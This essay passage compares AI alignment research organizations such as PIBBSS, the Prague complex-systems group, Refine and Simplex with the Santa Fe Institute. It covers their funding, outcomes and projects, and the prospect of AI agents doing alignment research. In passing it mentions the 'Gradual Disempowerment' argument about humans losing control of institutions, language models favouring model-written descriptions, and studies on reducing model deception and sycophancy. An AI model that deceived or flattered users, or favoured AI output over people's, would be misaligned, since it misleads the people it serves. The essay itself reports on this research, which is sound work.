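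PIBBSS's *Retrospective* (2024) reports that the 2023 programme had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, included six weeks together in Prague, and needed the equivalent of about one and a half full-time organizers. It cost roughly $30,000 per fellow. Some of the projects would have suited Santa Fe well. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, ran experiments on whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, stronger model lacks. Ninell Oldenburg built a simulated society in which newcomers work out unwritten rules by watching who obeys and who breaks them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued that courts should hold AI developers strictly liable and use punitive damages to make them pay for risks that no insurer could cover.

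The evidence that the programme succeeds comes mostly from the people in it. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher. The organizers were also much happier with the research in 2023 than in 2022, but the average fellow in 2023 had about three more years of research experience, so the improvement may be due to stronger fellows rather than the programme. Some career changes the organizers describe are harder to explain this way. Matthew Clarke, for example, was a biomedical researcher who moved into AI safety and found that certain features inside language models tend to occur together, though researchers had often treated them as independent.

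Funding has been unsteady. In 2024 the organizers cut the closing retreat to save money and regretted it. They later asked donors for $3 million for 18 months, or $1.2 million for a reduced one-year programme. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended three grants worth about $1.7 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*.

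The organization is now called Principles of Intelligence and is expanding. Its latest call for applications, PIBBSS (2026), announced its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. About 20 researchers will receive $3,000 a month, plus housing and meals. The organization reports more than 73 alumni, some of them at Anthropic, Google and the British government's AI Security Institute. Early in 2026 it also advertised postdoctoral posts at C$70,000 to C$90,000 a year, a move towards the longer appointments that Gell-Mann wanted at Santa Fe.

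The postdocs will work on mathematical theories of neural networks, several of which come from physics. In 2023 the organizers had already noticed that they were making more progress with neuroscientists and specialists in dynamical systems than with researchers who study social systems. The fellowship still invites political theorists and linguists, but its leaning towards physics and mathematics resembles what happened at Santa Fe, where biologists took more ideas from physics than physicists took from biology.

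### The Prague group, Refine and Simplex

Jan Kulveit, a physicist, helped found the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague while he still had a post at FHI. The group's starting idea is the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. There is one between a user and an AI assistant, and another between the company that makes the assistant and the government that regulates it. Researchers usually study one interface and ignore the others, but the Prague group thinks the interfaces affect each other. For example, a new liability law changes what the company trains the assistant to do, which changes what the user gets.

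The group draws its methods from machine learning, information theory, network theory and ecology, according to the Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence*, which lists five contributors. In Filan's (2024) interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit also discussed hierarchical agency, the question of how agents such as companies can consist of smaller agents with their own aims. The group was to receive $706,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, including $306,000 in matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group*.

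The group has so far produced both arguments and experiments. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Ammann and four co-authors argued that people could lose control of their economies and governments without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could remove that need. In another project, based on the design of experiments on discrimination in hiring, the group showed language models pairs of descriptions of similar products, papers or films, one written by a person and one by a model. The models tended to choose the option a model had described. Other laboratories can repeat the experiment, so it should be clear in a few years whether the finding lasts.

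Refine failed, and its organizer, Adam Shimi, promptly said so. The London company Conjecture ran the programme from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that the few existing mentors were steering newcomers into the few existing lines of research, and that Refine would help people develop their own. After one cohort, he announced in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that no more were planned. Reaching the goal would have taken more effort than the company was giving it, and MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with alignment mentors, was growing fast. Shimi later wrote in a comment on the retrospective that MATS and PIBBSS were filling the gap that had prompted Refine.

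Three months is very little time to invent a research programme. The Santa Fe collaborations that lasted usually began with people who already had a programme and came back for years.

Simplex has come closest to success among these organizations. Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, and Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, founded it to apply computational mechanics to neural networks. Its main result so far is their finding that small transformers track belief states. Simplex describes itself as a small team joining physics and computational neuroscience, and its backers include the Astera Institute (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*).

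The credit is hard to assign. Crutchfield had developed the theory and taught it to Riechers. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who advises PIBBSS, identified Riechers as someone who could help with alignment. Shai held one of PIBBSS's longer fellowships, which pay researchers for six months or more, and PIBBSS lists the first transformer paper among its own achievements. It also notes that the paper was the most popular research post of 2024 on two alignment forums, which measures only attention. But the programme gave Shai, a neuroscientist, time to work on a physicist's theory, and he calls the fellowship probably the best research experience of his career.

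### The cases compared

| Case | Fields it joined | Main money | Who could end it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Computer Laboratory | Engineering, biology, psychiatry | Military grants | Its sponsors | Early parallel computers, autopoiesis |
| Harvard Social Relations | Sociology, anthropology, psychology | Harvard | Its own professors, by leaving | Students and methods, no common theory |
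| FHI | Philosophy, computing, mathematics, economics | James Martin, then Open Philanthropy | The Faculty of Philosophy | Study of existential risk, Centre for the Governance of AI |
| PIBBSS | Natural and social sciences with alignment | Foundations and individual donors | Its donors | More than 73 alumni |
| Prague group | Physics, ecology, machine learning | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Its donors or the university | Arguments about AI and institutions, experiments on models |
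| Refine | Open to any | Long-Term Future Fund | Conjecture | One cohort |
| Simplex | Physics, neuroscience | Astera and others | Its founders and donors | Studies of belief states in transformers |

The first three ended for different reasons. At Illinois the sponsors changed their rules, at Harvard the professors went back to their disciplines, and at Oxford the host would no longer administer the institute. None ended because someone showed that its research was wrong. An institute can protect itself against one of these dangers and remain open to the others. Santa Fe has no host faculty that could close it, but as a result it has to raise most of its budget every year.

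The four alignment cases are linked by people who have worked with more than one of them. Ammann has worked with FHI, the Prague group and PIBBSS. Clem von Stengel belongs to the Prague group and directed the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship. Lucas Teixeira, who helped run Refine, later directed research at PIBBSS. These links are one way ideas survive when an organization closes, but they also mean that these people's praise for each other's programmes is not fully independent. Funding is concentrated too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both PIBBSS and the Prague group, and Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to FHI before it supported PIBBSS. A change of mind at one foundation could hurt several of these organizations at once.

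### The Santa Fe Institute's own work on AI

The institute has studied AI since its early years, when John Holland's genetic algorithms were a large part of its programme. Its recent work is mostly about what language models understand, which is a useful question for alignment but a different one from how to make a model do as its users intend.

Melanie Mitchell's group built puzzles in which a solver sees a few small grids of coloured squares change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each set of puzzles tests one concept, such as "inside" and "outside". In 2023 the group reported that people solved 91% of the puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 33%. Two years later Mitchell and other colleagues found that some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text. They then asked the models to state their rules and found a difference that the accuracy scores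 didn't show. Even the best models often relied on superficial features of the grids, and they described the intended concept far less often than people did.

The 2025 paper on emergence by David Krakauer, the institute's president, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and Mitchell concerns a claim with obvious importance for safety. Some researchers had reported that language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. If that is true, tests on a small model may give no warning of what a larger one can do. A group at Stanford led by Rylan Schaeffer had replied in 2023 that the jump can come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵:

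| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |

The model improves steadily, but anyone who counts only perfect answers sees almost nothing and then a leap.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that whether a model improves suddenly does not settle whether its abilities are emergent. They would instead want evidence that the model has reorganized internally, so that a few large-scale quantities now stand in for many small ones, as pressure does for water in a pipe. They also distinguish having many abilities from being intelligent, which they take to mean solving problems with less and less effort. In their view, a long list of abilities is therefore not evidence of intelligence. Their standard is clearer than sudden improvement, but the paper reviews other people's experiments, and it is still unknown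 whether anyone outside the institute will adopt the standard.

The institute's position as an outside critic has also become slightly more complicated, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-sponsored its closed meeting on AI in June 2026, and Mitchell's group tests both companies' models.

### Where the analogy with Santa Fe holds and where it breaks

Alignment researchers can experiment directly on the thing they study, which Santa Fe's economists and ecologists could not. John Maynard Smith's complaint about "fact-free science" would be hard to apply to someone who trains a network and then looks inside it. Checking results should also be quicker, because when researchers publish their code and models, others can try to replicate an experiment in days. Five years passed before anyone showed that Packard's experiment on the edge of chaos did not replicate, and even then some of his settings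 were missing.

Experiments that are easy to run are not always good ones, though, and Packard's was also a computer experiment. In its appeal to donors, PIBBSS complains that researchers who interpret neural networks do too little to rule out chance explanations, and that the culture of machine learning rewards climbing leaderboards. PIBBSS favours experiments on present models as long as they lead towards theories that will hold for later ones. One main disagreement between these institutes and their critics is whether this is possible. If future AI systems work on quite different principles, a theory of today's transformers may be useless.

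A more serious problem with the analogy is that companies hold the strongest models. Visitors to Santa Fe could study the same objects as everyone else, because no firm owned the immune system or the ecology of a lake. A fellow on $3,000 a month will normally study small models, and the argument about emergence is why it matters whether these behave like large ones. Visitors to Santa Fe also went home to their universities, published freely and later returned to the institute. Alumni of PIBBSS and FHI have gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where their employers decide what they may publish.

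Researchers who move to AI companies are better off than Santa Fe's postdocs, who often struggled to find a department that would hire them. The moves may also be good for safety, if the researchers bring what they learned to the companies that build the models. Jan Leike worked at FHI before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The major developers adopted this method. But an institute that keeps losing its best people to companies will find it hard to criticize those companies or to finish projects that take ten years.

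Time may be the biggest difference. Thirty-five years passed between Crutchfield and Young's paper on causal states and its use on transformers. In its appeal, PIBBSS put significant weight on superintelligent AI arriving in about 3 to 15 years, which means between 2028 and 2040 if counted from the start of 2025. A result published now would reach the ten-year mark for durability in late 2036, more than two-thirds of the way through that range. In late 2022, after eight months of work, Conjecture judged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and that solving the problem in time would require going much faster than ordinary science.

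An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a slow project has a 10% chance of success and needs ten years, a quick one has a 4% chance and needs two years, and there is a 90% chance of having at least two years.

| Chance of having ten years | Value of the slow project | Value of the quick project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.10 × 0.3 = 3.0% | 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.6% |
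| 60% | 0.10 × 0.6 = 6.0% | 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.6% |

Two donors can thus agree about the quality of the research and still disagree about funding it. A donor who gave PIBBSS $25,000 wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that much of what it supports is "blue sky" research with a low chance of succeeding, but that it might be critical if the easier methods fail or if there turns out to be more time than expected. This reasoning supports funding some of this research, but not devoting the whole field to it.

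Some of Santa Fe's own work also spread faster than the example of causal states suggests. Girvan and Newman's method for finding communities could be tested immediately on the social network of a karate club, and other scientists adopted it within a few years. The results that spread quickly were those that solved a problem somebody already had. Institutes under time pressure therefore have a reason to start with such problems and leave grand theory for later, though they also face the most competition there.

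### What AI agents may take over

Some of that competition now comes from AI. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents had to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

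The experiment does not show that the same methods work on the strongest models, and ideas given on request are a poor substitute for what the same 28 people might do in a year. Still, it matters for the design of an institute. If a failure has a score that an agent can try to improve, paying a dozen visitors to spend a week thinking up remedies is probably no longer a good use of money. An agent can try far more remedies and measure them all, so it needn't judge in advance which are promising.

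However, somebody has to define the score, and many of the problems that worry alignment researchers do not have one. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a society is gradually losing control of its institutions, or whether a model has a concept or only a trick that gives the same answer. Designing Mitchell's puzzles took knowledge of how people form concepts, and her group had to change its measure within two years. A psychologist, an economist or a biologist who studies ants might add something to this kind of work that a machine-learning team and its agents lack.

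Agents could also remove an obstacle for such people. PIBBSS pairs senior theorists with experienced engineers because the theorists usually cannot run experiments on neural networks. If agents can do most of the engineering, a small institute can test its own ideas, and Santa Fe's old excuse for having no laboratory becomes weaker.

Choosing what to work on is a different skill, and here the evidence is less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety research proposals by asking which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human would do so 77% of the time. Sixty per cent is about 55 pairs. Someone tossing a coin would get 55 or more about once in 25 attempts, so the best of several models could easily have been lucky.

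The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the chosen research succeeded, so it is less encouraging than it looks for institutes, whose main activity is choosing people and questions. Even the human figure implies disagreement on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Experts may also share a blind spot, as the founders of Santa Fe, FHI and Refine all believed the experts of their day did. An interdisciplinary institute adds something only if its choices turn out better than those of ordinary reviewers. None of these organizations has published a comparison of the proposals it accepted with the ones it turned down, so nobody can yet say whether its choices were better.
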